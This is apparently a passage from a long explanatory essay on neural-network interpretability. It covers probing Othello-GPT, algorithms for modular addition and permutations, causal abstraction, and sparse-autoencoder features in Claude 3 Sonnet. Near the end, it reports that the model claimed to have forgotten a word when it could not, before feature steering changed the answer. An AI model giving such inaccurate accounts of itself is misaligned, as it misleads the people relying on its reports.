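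A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real tags and 71.2% on the random ones. A nonlinear probe scored 97.3% and 92.8%. Hewitt and Liang call the gap between the two scores selectivity, and it was 26.0 points for the linear probe but 4.5 for the nonlinear one. The nonlinear probe's high score on the real tags is weaker evidence about ELMo because the probe did nearly as well on the random ones. When Hewitt and Liang cut the probe's hidden layer from 1,000 neurons to 10, the probe scored about the same on the real tags, but its score on the random ones fell to 80.6%.

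Control tasks attribute success on random labels to the probe alone, but the activations may also contribute by making each word easy to identify, which makes its label easier to memorise. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) describes a probing method that scored 74.48% on random tags. By Hewitt and Liang's measure, it was the least selective method in the comparison, but other tests in the same paper suggested the opposite.

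The same concern applies to Li and colleagues' nonlinear probes. As *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes, the probe might have computed the board instead of reading it from the network. The untrained network is a useful null model, because the same kind of probe got at least 25.4% of squares wrong when applied to it. The probe therefore couldn't work out the board from just any activations that preserve some information about the moves. But the concern was partly right. If the trained network represents ownership and whose turn it is, the nonlinear probe worked out each piece's colour itself by multiplying the two.

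A good control also has to rule out the most likely shortcut. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), that shortcut was the activations' position in the chain of reasoning, so one control gave each position a random label. In Othello, the obvious shortcut is to remember who placed each disc and ignore the flips.

Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, measured how well this shortcut predicts the board without using Othello-GPT's activations. He trained classifiers on summaries of the moves that recorded whether each square had been played on, by which player and how long ago. These summaries describe the board as if no disc ever flipped. The classifiers got 80% of squares right for colour and 81% for ownership.

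Garg's linear colour probe scored only 74%, so its accuracy is no evidence that the network tracks flips. The linear ownership probe scored 99%, closing 92% of the gap between the shortcut's score and a perfect one. The shortcut is a harder baseline to beat than the untrained network in Nanda and colleagues' paper, where a linear probe never got more than 37% right, which is worse than always answering "empty".

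Even an excellent probe score doesn't show that the network uses the information the probe reads, so researchers also need interventions. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, give the example of activations that predict when a language model will refuse a request. An earlier layer might influence both the activations and the refusal, in which case changing the activations wouldn't affect the refusal.

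### Changing who owns a square

Suppose three neighbouring squares in a row are, in order, empty, "yours" and "mine". A move to the empty square is legal because it traps the middle disc. If a researcher changes the activations so that they represent the middle disc as "mine", the move would no longer trap anything in that direction. Unless it traps discs in another direction, the network should stop predicting it.

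Li and colleagues ran this kind of experiment with their colour probe. They picked a square and adjusted the activations in small steps until the probe's output was the colour they wanted, repeating this at each layer from the middle of the network onwards. They then compared the network's top N predictions with the N legal moves on the altered board, counting both wrong inclusions and omissions. The network made 0.12 errors per case on average, compared with 2.68 when they left the activations alone. On boards that no legal game could produce, the average was 0.06, compared with 2.59. These boards can't have appeared in training, so this is strong evidence that the network's predictions depend on a representation of the board.

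Nanda and colleagues needed only one fixed direction for each label and square. To change a square from "yours" to "mine", they added a multiple of that square's "mine" direction to the activations at every layer. This gave 0.10 errors per case, compared with 2.72 without the change. Adding the "empty" direction to erase a disc gave 0.02, compared with 2.73.

These experiments show that the network uses its representation of the board, but they don't settle which labels are right, because editing by colour worked almost as well as editing by ownership. A researcher could test this by changing only the network's representation of whose turn it is, in a layer late enough that the network has already represented the board. If the network works with colours, it should then predict the other player's legal moves, but if it works with ownership, its predictions should hardly change, because the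 same discs are still "mine" and "yours".

Nanda and colleagues found some evidence for ownership that doesn't depend on the probes. Othello-GPT has attention heads, which carry information from earlier moves in a game to later ones. Some heads drew only on the current player's earlier moves, and others only on the opponent's. Heads of both kinds therefore switched between black's and white's moves at every turn.

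### Whose preference is linearity?

The Othello probes are circular in vocabulary. A probe trained to classify squares as "black", "white" or "empty" can't output "mine", however clearly the activations represent it. Nanda and colleagues themselves warn of "projecting our preconceptions" onto a model. Their own probes had the same limitation. Othello-GPT also has directions for which discs have just flipped, but the researchers found these only after training a probe to look for them.

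The evidence for the result wasn't circular, though. Both sets of labels seemed reasonable beforehand, and most people would have tried "black" and "white" first. Those labels failed a test that "mine" and "yours" passed on the same network, using games that weren't used to train the probes. If choosing the labels guaranteed success, "black" and "white" would have passed too.

A sceptic can reply that the colour labels failed only because the test required a linear probe. A nonlinear probe reads colour with about 98% accuracy, and anyone who knows whether a disc is "mine" or "yours" and whose turn it is can work out its colour. Nanda and colleagues give the similar example of a network that calculates gravity and has a neuron whose activation is the square of the distance between two objects. We could call this a nonlinear representation of distance or a linear representation of distance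 squared, and Newton's law uses distance squared. They conclude that what counts as a natural feature "may be in the eye of the beholder".

One reason to prefer linear probes, apart from the interpreter's convenience, is that they find properties the next layer can use immediately, since each of its neurons also starts by taking a weighted sum. Other properties need further calculation. Ownership also suits the game, because the rule for a legal move is the same for both players when we state it in terms of "mine" and "yours". But a network with eight layers can do plenty of further calculation, so it may still use a property that takes two steps to read.

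The evidence therefore supports a fairly narrow claim, that ownership, unlike colour, is available to the next layer in one step. The claim also depends on keeping the relabelling simple. Nanda and colleagues used one rule for every square and every game, but a researcher who could relabel each position separately could make almost anything look linear.

The "mine" and "yours" labels depend on whose turn it is, which was worked out from whether the move number was odd or even. But a player with no legal move has to pass, and the list of moves doesn't record passes, so the labels are swapped after a pass. Garg found that the network still predicted a legal move 98.67% of the time in these positions, so it probably doesn't rely on counting moves alone. Testing the probes only on these positions would show whether the "mine" direction follows the real turn or the move number.

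### A board or a collection of local rules

A list of labels for all 64 squares would still be merely a dictionary. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) describes the usual, stronger account of Othello-GPT, in which the network first updates its board and then uses the board to find legal moves. This is a claim of correspondence, and if it is true, the correct board should appear in an earlier layer than the correct moves.

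Nanda and colleagues found that this prediction often failed late in the game. From about move 30, the network sometimes had all the legal moves right in an earlier layer than the full board, and this became more common as the game went on. This may be because few squares are empty by then and most of them are legal, so a simpler rule might be enough. But changing the ownership of a disc late in the game still changed the predicted moves correctly, with 0.112 errors per case compared with 1.988 without the change. The network may have a shortcut and still use the board to refine its answer.

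Later work has studied how individual neurons update the board and pick out moves. *From States to Dynamics* (Cao, Hindupur and Ba, 2026) summarises two examples. In the 2024 post *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics*, Lin and colleagues described a neuron that activates after a particular kind of trapping move and helps to flip the opponent's discs in the network's representation of the board. In 2025, Singh and colleagues fitted a decision tree to each neuron, with the true board as input, to describe the neuron's activity using simple conditions on squares. The neurons that matched the trapping rule were concentrated in layers 5 and 6.

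A network can have both a board and these local rules, though people sometimes present them as alternatives. It could keep an accurate record of every square and update it with hundreds of rules such as "if someone has just played here and the next two squares are yours and mine, flip the first one". A person would write one general rule and apply it in all eight directions. If the network uses many special cases, the labels for the squares are still right, but it is wrong to describe the network as following the general rule. The network's representations of different squares may also share some structure. In *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions* (2026), Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg argue that separate probes for each square miss this structure, because a square's position and its owner are distinct concepts.

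A more direct test is to reach the same position by two different orders of moves, since a network that relies on the board should make the same predictions both times. Cao and colleagues report that the version trained on championship games failed a test of this kind by Vafa and colleagues. It predicted a move after one opening but not after another that led to the same position. It also produced mostly invalid games when the researchers replaced even a small fraction of its moves with other legal ones. Yet Li and colleagues' nonlinear probes could read more than 90% of the squares from a network trained on championship games. The version trained on random games had neither of these failures, so whether a network relies on a board seems to depend heavily on its training data.

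Cao and colleagues studied the version trained on random games and tested whether its activations also reveal illegal moves. They used three kinds: playing on an occupied square, playing on an empty square without trapping any discs, and making a move that would have been legal for the other player. Linear probes could tell legal moves from illegal ones and distinguish the three kinds. The third kind is the most relevant to "mine" and "yours", because detecting it depends on assigning each disc to the right player.

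Cao and colleagues also tried a method that needed no labels, based on how far the activations shift from one move to the next. Given a random illegal move and a random legal one, it scored the illegal move higher about 68% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. With the best of eight kinds of learned dictionary, this rose to about 75%. All of these results are associations. They leave for future work whether pushing the activations towards one kind of violation would make the network choose that kind of illegal move.

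## The arithmetic network and the algorithms it can be matched to

Othello-GPT seems to keep track of a board, but nobody has written down every step it takes from the list of moves to its prediction. Researchers have tried to do this for networks that learned much simpler tasks, such as adding two numbers. They propose a complete algorithm and claim that each of its quantities corresponds to something inside the network.

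In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) studied addition modulo 113, in which two whole numbers are added and only the remainder after dividing by 113 is kept, so 100 + 20 gives 7. Hours on a clock work the same way with 12, so three hours after 10 o'clock is 1 o'clock.

They trained a one-layer transformer, a small version of the kind of network behind language models, on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers. At first it memorised those pairs and did badly on the others. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, it began to answer nearly all the others correctly, a delayed improvement known as grokking. It couldn't have memorised answers to pairs it had never seen, so it must have learned a general method.

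### Adding numbers as angles

Nanda and colleagues concluded that the network places the numbers around a circle and adds their angles. The first step turns each number a into two values, cos(wa) and sin(wa), where w = 2πk/113. The whole number k, called the frequency, sets how many times the numbers 0 to 112 wind around the circle.

The second step combines the values for a and b, using the addition formulas from school trigonometry:

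cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)·cos(wb) − sin(wa)·sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa)·cos(wb) + cos(wa)·sin(wb)

The third step gives every possible answer c a score:

cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b))·cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b))·sin(wc)

A cosine has its largest value, 1, when its angle is zero or a whole number of turns. The score is therefore highest when c equals a + b or differs from it by a multiple of 113.

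We can work through 3 + 4 modulo 5 by hand. With k = 1, each number is worth 72°, so 3 is at 216° and 4 is at 288°. Their cosines are −0.809 and 0.309, and their sines are −0.588 and −0.951. The addition formulas give

cos(w(3 + 4)) = (−0.809)(0.309) − (−0.588)(−0.951) = −0.809

sin(w(3 + 4)) = (−0.588)(0.309) + (−0.809)(−0.951) = 0.588

These are the cosine and sine of 144°, the angle of 2 on the circle. The table gives the score for each possible answer with k = 1, with k = 2 (144° per number), and with the two scores added together.

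| Answer c | Score with k = 1 | Score with k = 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.809 | 0.309 | −0.5 |
| 1 | 0.309 | −0.809 | −0.5 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 3 | 0.309 | −0.809 | −0.5 |
| 4 | −0.809 | 0.309 | −0.5 |

Either frequency alone gives the right answer, but the total score separates the right answer much more clearly from the wrong ones. This matters more with 113 numbers, because neighbours on the circle are so close that the best wrong answer scores 0.998 with a single frequency. Different frequencies put different numbers next to each other, so a wrong answer that scores high on one circle usually scores low on another.

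### What happened when they removed the circles

The researchers chose to describe the network's activations using sines and cosines. Fourier analysis can rewrite any list of 113 numbers as a mixture of a constant and 56 frequencies, so the evidence for the algorithm is how few frequencies were needed, not the fact that such a description exists. Only five (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52) played a significant part in the later steps, whereas a network that had memorised its answers would probably have used many.

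Nanda and colleagues then replaced or removed parts of the network and measured the loss, which is lower when the network gives the right answer a higher probability. Ten directions in its neuron activations carried the cosine and sine for each of the five frequencies.

| Change to the network | Loss |
|---|---|
| No change | 0.00000024 |
| Replace 433 of the 512 neurons with simple formulas, each using one frequency | 0.00000025 |
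| Keep only the parts of those neurons that match the cosine or sine of w(a + b) | 0.00000006 |
| Keep only the ten directions | 0.00000012 |
| Remove only the ten directions | 5.27 |

Giving every answer the same probability would produce a loss of 4.73, so removing the ten directions made the network worse than guessing. Two of the other changes lowered the loss, which suggests that what the algorithm left out was mostly noise.

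The researchers also examined earlier stages of training. Between about 1,400 and 9,400 passes through the data, the network relied increasingly on the five frequencies, although its results on new pairs barely changed. Knowing the algorithm therefore let the researchers detect progress that was not visible in the network's answers, but they knew which frequencies to follow only because they had studied the finished network.

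Similar networks may learn the same identities from quite different inputs. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) reports these identities in an image-generating network that takes pictures of the two numbers as input and produces a picture of the answer.

### The clock and the pizza

Networks that place numbers on circles can add them in different ways. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) called the method above the Clock and found that some networks use another, the Pizza. Instead of adding the two angles, these networks average the two points, which usually gives a point inside the circle.

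Here are the averages for three sums that all equal 2 modulo 5:

| Sum | Average of the two points | Angle | Distance from the centre |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 + 1 | (0.31, 0.95) | 72° | 1.00 |
| 3 + 4 | (−0.25, −0.77) | 252° | 0.81 |
| 0 + 2 | (0.10, 0.29) | 72° | 0.31 |

The angles 72° and 252° point in opposite directions, so all three averages lie on one line through the centre. The averages for pairs that add up to 3 lie on a different line. The network can therefore find the answer by identifying which line the average is on, like finding which slice of a pizza a piece of pepperoni is on. The Clock has to multiply values from the two inputs together, but the Pizza only needs absolute values, which ordinary neurons can easily compute.

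Both methods can get every sum right, so accuracy can't tell us which one a network uses. But they give different scores. The Pizza's score for an answer c is

|cos(w(a − b)/2)| · cos(w(a + b − c))

which is the Clock's score multiplied by the average's distance from the centre. The Clock gives the correct answer a score of 1 in all three examples, while the Pizza gives it 1.00, 0.81 and 0.31. If a and b are nearly opposite each other on the circle, their average is close to the centre and the Pizza can hardly tell the answers apart.

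Zhong and colleagues compared two networks trained on addition modulo 59. One had ordinary attention, the mechanism that carries information between positions, and the other had attention fixed at a constant value. When they reduced the second network's inputs to one circle at a time, the Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variation in its scores, compared with about 75% for the Clock formula. The reduced network got 33% of sums right and failed completely for certain differences between a and b, as the Pizza algorithm predicts. The accuracy of the network with ordinary attention didn't depend on that difference.

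This settles the question for those two networks, but 75% might have looked like decent support for the Clock if nobody had thought of the Pizza. When Zhong and colleagues gradually increased the strength of attention, networks switched fairly sharply from the Pizza to the Clock, and some may have combined the two. Many networks fitted neither description. Only 34% of the one-layer networks that learned the task met the researchers' strict standard for arranging numbers in circles, and the share was 6% to 12% for networks with two to four layers.

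McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argue that the Clock and the Pizza are versions of a single, more abstract algorithm. It resembles using the Chinese remainder theorem to find a number from its remainders. For example, five numbers from 0 to 14 leave 1 when divided by 3 (1, 4, 7, 10 and 13), and of these, only 7 leaves 2 when divided by 5.

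A prime number such as 113 has no factors other than 1 and itself, so the networks can't do exactly this. McCracken and colleagues propose that each neuron instead picks out a group of answers close together on one of the circles, and that the network combines groups from several circles. They found this pattern in Clock networks, Pizza networks and simpler networks without attention. The number of frequencies also grew roughly with the logarithm of the modulus, as their theory predicted.

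They compare this to two programmers writing the same search procedure with different data structures. Likewise, two networks can calculate their scores differently, as Zhong and colleagues say, and still narrow down the answer in the same way, as McCracken and colleagues say. To know which sums a damaged network will get wrong, we need the more detailed description of how it calculates its scores.

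### Matrices or cosets

A harder dispute concerns networks that combine permutations, ways of rearranging a set of objects. There are 120 ways to rearrange five cards, and doing one rearrangement after another always gives one of the same 120. The network takes two permutations as input and has to output their combination. *Grokking as a Subspace Search* (2026) notes that the test contains only new pairs of permutations that appeared in training, so the network has to learn how they combine.

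Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, explained this with representations, in the mathematical sense. A representation ρ assigns each permutation a matrix, a square grid of numbers, so that multiplying the matrices for a and b gives the matrix for their combination ab. On this account, the network looks up the matrices ρ(a) and ρ(b), multiplies them, and scores each answer c by

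trace(ρ(a)·ρ(b)·ρ(c⁻¹))

where c⁻¹ is the permutation that undoes c, and the trace is the sum of the numbers on the diagonal. The score is highest when c = ab, because the matrices then cancel out to the identity matrix. The Clock is a special case in which every matrix is a rotation.

The evidence looked as good as the evidence for the Clock. Scores calculated from two representations explained 85% of the variation in the network's own scores, and replacing the network's scores with them reduced the loss by 70%. Chughtai and colleagues also removed the part of the neurons' activations that matched the main matrix product. That part accounted for only 11% of the variation in those neurons, but removing it raised the loss from almost zero to 7.55, much worse than guessing.

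Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, copied the set-up and reached a different conclusion. They found no evidence that the network multiplies matrices, apart from the +1s and −1s that record whether a permutation is even or odd. They proposed that it sorts permutations into cosets, which are sets of permutations that share a certain property. One coset, for example, contains all the permutations that move the card in place 5 to place 1.

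Suppose the first rearrangement moves the card in place 5 to place i, and the second moves the card in place j to place 1. Together they move the card from place 5 to place 1 exactly when i = j. The neuron in Stander and colleagues' example adds a number that depends on i (−4, −2, 0, 2 or 4 for i = 1 to 5) to one that depends on j (4, 2, 0, −2 or −4 for j = 1 to 5). The sum is 2(i − j), which is zero only when i and j match. For example, it is −2 + 2 = 0 when i and j are both 2, and 2 + 2 = 4 when i is 4 and j is 2.

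The neuron then replaces negative sums with zero, so it is inactive when i is smaller than j. A second neuron with the signs reversed can cover those cases. Activity in either neuron rules out a coset, and with enough cosets the network can identify the combined permutation.

This account predicts how some unusual changes would affect the network. If the network only has to detect whether a sum is zero, keeping the size of negative sums should help, because one neuron could then replace two. Stander and colleagues replaced the neurons' usual rule with the absolute value, without retraining, and the average loss over 128 networks fell from about two in a million to less than one in a trillion. Reversing the signs of both inputs made no difference, while reversing just one reduced accuracy to zero. They say the representation account doesn't predict the improvement from absolute values.

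They also showed mathematically that neurons sorting permutations into cosets would produce much of the pattern that Chughtai and colleagues had found. The removal experiments therefore couldn't show which account was right, because both imply that the network needs those parts of its activations.

In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) found structure that both teams had missed. For the permutations of five cards, one representation gives each permutation a matrix that rearranges five evenly spaced points in four-dimensional space. The network's weights contain such sets of points. The permutations that move one chosen point to another form a coset, so the matrices and the cosets are closely connected. The network can use this rearrangement without doing the full matrix multiplication that Chughtai and colleagues described.

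Wu and colleagues tested their description by trying to prove how accurate the network must be. They wrote a program that uses the description to build an idealised version of the network. The program calculates how far the right answer's score leads the others in that version, and how much the real network's scores can differ from it at most. If that difference is too small to change the winner, the real network must be right. A poor description weakens the guarantee but can't make the program overstate the network's accuracy.

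For 45% of the networks trained on permutations of five cards, the program guaranteed an accuracy of at least 95% and ran three times faster than trying every pair. Wu and colleagues couldn't get a useful guarantee from either of the earlier descriptions alone. This is good evidence that their description is more complete, at least for those networks. A weak guarantee for the others could mean that the description is wrong or that the proof method's bounds are too loose.

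### Swapping values between two runs

*A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) distinguishes an explanation that gives the same outputs as a network from one whose steps also match the network's. Causal abstraction, which Atticus Geiger and colleagues developed for neural networks from 2021 onwards, is a general way to test whether the steps match. A researcher writes down an algorithm, assigns each of its internal variables to a place in the network, and checks whether changing a variable has the same effect as changing the matching place in the network.

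The usual test is an interchange intervention, which copies an internal value from one run of the network into another. Suppose a network adds three numbers, a, b and d, modulo 5. A researcher thinks that it first calculates t = a + b and then adds d, and that a certain group of neurons holds t.

1. She runs the network on 3 + 4 + 1. The algorithm gives t = 2 and the answer 3.
2. She runs it on 1 + 3 + 0 and records the activations of the chosen neurons. Here t = 4 and the answer is 4.
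3. She runs 3 + 4 + 1 again, but replaces the activations of those neurons with the recorded ones.

The algorithm now has t = 4 and d = 1, so it predicts 0, which isn't the right answer to either sum. If the network still answers 3, those neurons probably don't affect this calculation. If it answers 4, the researcher may have copied the whole answer instead of a partial sum. If the neurons hold b + d instead, the copied value is 3, and adding a = 3 gives 1. These algorithms give the same results on ordinary sums, but the swap distinguishes them.

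We can write the requirement as

N(x, with z taken from y) = A(x, with t taken from y)

where N is the network, A is the algorithm, x and y are the two inputs, z is the chosen part of the network and t is the variable it is supposed to hold. If this is true for every pair of inputs and for every variable, including changes to several variables at once, the algorithm matches the network on all the swaps we can make. In practice, researchers test a sample and report how often the prediction was correct.

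The variable may be spread over many neurons, so later methods search for a direction, or a small set of directions, that passes the swap test. These methods can find a variable that no single neuron holds, but they also give the researcher more ways to make a match.

### Can any network be matched to any algorithm?

The philosopher Hilary Putnam argued in 1988 that, on a loose enough definition of implementation, a rock implements every finite automaton, a machine that moves through a fixed set of states. Suppose a rock warming in the sun passes through four physical states, and we want it to implement a machine that goes A, B, A, B. If we define A as "the first or third state" and B as "the second or fourth state", the rock goes through the same sequence as the machine.

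Putnam's argument assumes that the rock never returns to the same state, that we may group its states however we like, and that the match only has to cover what actually happened. David Chalmers and others rejected the last assumption because they held that a system implements a machine only if it would also behave correctly in situations that didn't arise. Interchange interventions meet part of this requirement by creating such situations. The rock has no obvious part that we could swap to make it go from A to A.

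In 1928 the mathematician Max Newman made a related objection to Bertrand Russell's view that we know only the structure of the physical world. We can number the seats in a 113-seat cinema from 0 to 112 and say that two seats "add up" to a third whenever their numbers do, modulo 113. This relation between the seats has exactly the structure of addition modulo 113, but its existence tells us only how many seats there are. Newman's objection assumes that any relation counts, however artificial. If we allow only relations that make a difference to how the seats affect one another, the claim that the seats have this structure becomes false, but we have then added something beyond structure.

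*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter et al., 2025) showed that causal abstraction has a similar problem. If the mapping between network and algorithm can be any function, then under certain conditions any network can be matched perfectly to any algorithm that gives the same outputs. Roughly, the conditions are that the network keeps different inputs distinct in every layer, that every output can still be reached from every layer, and that the layers have enough room for the algorithm's variables.

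In the three-number sum, for example, if each input produces different activations, a sufficiently complicated mapping can recover a, b and d from them and calculate t itself. When the researcher changes t, the mapping can find activations that lead the network to the answer the algorithm requires. The swap test then succeeds even if the network never calculates a + b, because the mapping calculates it instead.

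Sutter and colleagues also tested language models with random, untrained weights on a task that requires choosing which of two names should complete a sentence. Untrained models can't do the task, but with flexible mappings, 100% of the swaps gave the result the algorithm predicted. This null model shows that a perfect score from such a mapping is no evidence about what a network has learned.

Rival explanations can also arise without complicated mappings. Méloux and colleagues (2025) studied networks that compute simple logical functions and are small enough for researchers to list all the possible explanations of a given kind. They either started by finding part of a network that reproduced its behaviour, or started with an algorithm and looked for where the network might implement it. Either way, several explanations usually passed the tests. Different parts of a network could reproduce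 the same behaviour, one part could have several interpretations, and several algorithms could match the same network.

These results depend on the standards for an acceptable explanation and on the tiny networks tested, so they don't prove that rival explanations of larger networks can never be told apart. Joshi and colleagues describe the general situation as an equivalence class, a set of hypotheses that the available tests can't separate. A new kind of test can shrink the class, as the absolute-value experiment did for the permutation networks by favouring cosets after the removal experiments were inconclusive.

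### Making a match harder to achieve

One reply is to restrict the mapping. Most researchers use linear mappings, which are much less able to do the calculation themselves. Sutter and colleagues object that the definition of causal abstraction doesn't require linearity, and that without that requirement there is no principled way to decide how complicated a mapping may be. As with the Othello board, a linear mapping finds values that the next layer can read in one step, but it can miss a variable that the network stores in a more complicated form.

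Another reply is to test the mapping on new inputs. If it has memorised which activations go with which sum, it should fail on sums that weren't used to find it. This test can detect memorisation, but not a mapping that has learned to add. The researcher should therefore also try the same kind of mapping on an untrained network, and on algorithms she has good reason to think are wrong.

A third reply is to count the length of the whole explanation, including the mapping. Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that good explanations compress what they explain by using its regularities, although a compressed file isn't automatically an explanation. The full table for addition modulo 113 has 12,769 entries. A description with five frequencies and three trigonometric formulas is much shorter, unless it also needs a mapping with 12,769 entries.

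Wu and colleagues apply a similar standard in their proofs without relying on anyone's sense of what is short. Their program has to guarantee the network's accuracy in less time than it would take to try every input, and a mapping that looks up each input separately saves no time. The proof also has to account for everything the real network does differently from the idealised one, so they can't dismiss the differences as noise. Two descriptions could still give equally good guarantees, and nobody has shown that this method works on a large language model.

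### What the correspondence adds to the labels

A dictionary for the network that adds modulo 113 might label each neuron by its frequency, such as "frequency 14" or "frequency 35". Every label could be accurate, and we still wouldn't know whether the network used the Clock algorithm, the Pizza algorithm or something else. We also couldn't use the labels alone to predict which sums become difficult when only one circle is left, as the Pizza formula does, or that a rule nobody used in training will improve the network, as the coset account does.

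The researchers needed sines, cosines and cosets to think of these algorithms, but that vocabulary didn't determine the test results. For the permutations, it even led to two different proposed answers.

Researchers still have to decide how much detail they want, since the Clock and the Pizza are different algorithms at one level of description and the same algorithm at another. Williams and colleagues point to causal abstraction as a framework that allows for different levels with different uses. Researchers also have to decide how much unexplained variation to tolerate, which parts of the network may hold a variable, and whether an explanation has to cover every network trained on the task or only one.

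Finally, the correspondence doesn't determine which number each input symbol stands for. Suppose we rename every number n as 2n modulo 113. Then 3 + 4 = 7 becomes 6 + 8 = 14, and every other sum also remains true. A circle with frequency 14 becomes a circle with frequency 7, but the weights don't change. Someone who had lost the researchers' list of input symbols could work out from the network that it adds modulo 113 and which symbol is zero. But there would be 112 equally good ways to assign the remaining numbers, so they would need the list to tell which symbol was meant to be 3.

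## The Golden Gate Bridge feature and learned dictionaries

For addition modulo 113, researchers could list every possible input and its correct answer. They can't do that for a large language model that translates Greek, finds bugs in code and recommends restaurants, so they have often started by using an algorithm to propose directions, then labelled them afterwards. The best known is the direction that researchers at Anthropic labelled "Golden Gate Bridge".

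### More directions than neurons

The superposition hypothesis, which Cammarata now disputes, builds on the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that a network represents each meaningful concept as a direction. A layer that produces 4,096 numbers has room for only 4,096 directions at right angles to one another, and a language model probably needs more concepts than that. But the layer has room for a vast number of directions that are *almost* at right angles, and the superposition hypothesis is that networks use these.

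Superposition causes interference, because measuring one direction also picks up a little of every other concept present. If the directions are random, the typical amount is 1/√4096, or 1/64 of the other concept's strength. With 20 other concepts present at strength 1, these errors typically add up to √20/64 = 0.07, which is small beside a real signal of 1. With 2,000, they add up to 0.70, and the signal is hard to make out. Superposition therefore works only if few concepts are present at once. This seems plausible for text, since most pages don't mention coffee, suspension bridges or tax law.

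If the hypothesis is right, each neuron contributes to thousands of directions and will look polysemantic, even if every direction has a single meaning. Researchers then have to recover the directions from the activations without knowing in advance what any of them mean.

### How a sparse autoencoder builds a dictionary

*Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) tackled this problem in a one-layer language model by using a sparse autoencoder, a small network that learns to rebuild another network's activations. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) applied the same method to Claude 3 Sonnet, which Anthropic was then selling to the public.

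Let x be the list of numbers that a layer produces at one position in a text. The sparse autoencoder approximates it as

x̂ = b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₘdₘ

where b is a fixed list of numbers (the bias), d₁ to dₘ are the directions in the dictionary, and f₁ to fₘ are the amounts of each. The autoencoder calculates each amount from x with a weighted sum and replaces negative results with zero, just as a simple neuron does. Training adjusts all the weights and directions to make the following loss small, on average, over a large collection of text:

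|x − x̂|² + λ(f₁|d₁| + f₂|d₂| + … + fₘ|dₘ|)

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is the sparsity penalty, which grows with the total amount of all the directions in use and is weighted by λ. The penalty includes the length of each direction, |d|, because otherwise the autoencoder could reduce it by making the directions very long and the amounts very small.

A two-dimensional example shows what the penalty does. Suppose an activation is the point (3, 4), the bias is zero, and λ is 1. Dictionary A has the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1). Dictionary B has (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, −0.6). All four have length 1, and either dictionary can rebuild the point perfectly:

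(3, 4) = 3·(1, 0) + 4·(0, 1)

(3, 4) = 5·(0.6, 0.8)

The penalty is 3 + 4 = 7 for A and 5 for B, so B has the lower loss. For the point (3, 0), A has the lower loss. It uses one direction, for a penalty of 3, while B uses 1.8 of its first direction and 2.4 of its second, for a penalty of 4.2. If four-fifths of the activations are at (3, 4) and the rest at (3, 0), B has the lower average penalty, but if the proportions are reversed, A has the lower average. A dictionary with both (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8) has a lower average penalty than either, because it has a separate entry for each pattern in the data.

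But exact reconstruction doesn't give the lowest loss. With dictionary B, using 4.5 of the first direction instead of 5 raises the error by 0.25 but lowers the penalty by 0.5. Templeton and colleagues list this tendency to underestimate the amounts as one of the method's known faults.

"Scaling Monosemanticity" reports three dictionaries, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million entries, built from activations halfway through Claude 3 Sonnet. On average, fewer than 300 entries were active on each token, and their sum accounted for at least 65% of the variation in the activations, leaving up to 35% that the dictionaries did not capture. About 65% of the entries in the largest dictionary were never active in a sample of 10 million tokens, which leaves roughly 12 million in use.

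The autoencoder learns its features without a list of human concepts, so this step avoids the circularity in vocabulary that limited Network Dissection and the first Othello probes. Templeton and colleagues say that dictionary learning would not have assumed "black" and "white" in the Othello case. But it might not have found "mine" and "yours", judging by the title of a report they cite, Robert Aizi's *Sparse autoencoders find only 9/180 board state features in OthelloGPT*.

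Human preferences do influence the choice of algorithm. Templeton and colleagues use the loss as a guide because, in their experience, dictionaries with a low loss tend to have interpretable entries. They also tried a different penalty, which improved their numerical measures but made the features harder to interpret, and they counted it as a failure. If researchers keep the methods that give readable entries, the entries are readable partly because of that selection. This is a mild form of circularity by definition, though the selection can't determine which particular entries appear.

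### Finding the bridge

Templeton and colleagues mainly found features by giving the model a phrase and checking which features were most active on it. On the word "Bridge" in "The Golden Gate Bridge", the most active was the famous Golden Gate Bridge feature, entry 31,164,353 of the largest dictionary. The next four responded to the word "bridge" in several languages, to phrases containing "Golden Gate", to "Bridge" in the names of particular bridges, and to landmarks such as Machu Picchu. Even this simple phrase therefore involves several overlapping features.

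A search that begins with a phrase still depends on the researcher's vocabulary, because it finds only features for concepts that someone thought to look for. Researchers can also look at whichever features are active. When Templeton and colleagues asked the model to forget a word, which it can't do, it answered that it had. They noticed that a feature for internal conflicts and dilemmas was active just before the answer. When they raised the feature to twice its maximum activation, the model answered with the word and an explanation that it couldn't forget it. They say they might not have predicted this feature.

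The researchers checked the bridge label by having another model, Claude 3 Opus, rate about 1,000 pieces of text on which the feature was active, from 0 (irrelevant to the bridge) to 3 (a clean match). The strongest activations were nearly all on references to the bridge. Some weaker ones were on references to other San Francisco landmarks, similar bridges and other monuments.

Templeton and colleagues also gave the model the first sentence of the Wikipedia article on the bridge in languages including Chinese, Japanese, Korean, Russian, Vietnamese and Greek, after removing any English in brackets. The Golden Gate Bridge feature had the highest average activation of any feature on every sentence. It was also active on photographs of the bridge, although they had trained the autoencoder only on activations from text. A feature that had only picked up the English phrase would have failed these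 tests, because the Greek and Chinese names share no letters with the English one and a photograph contains no letters.

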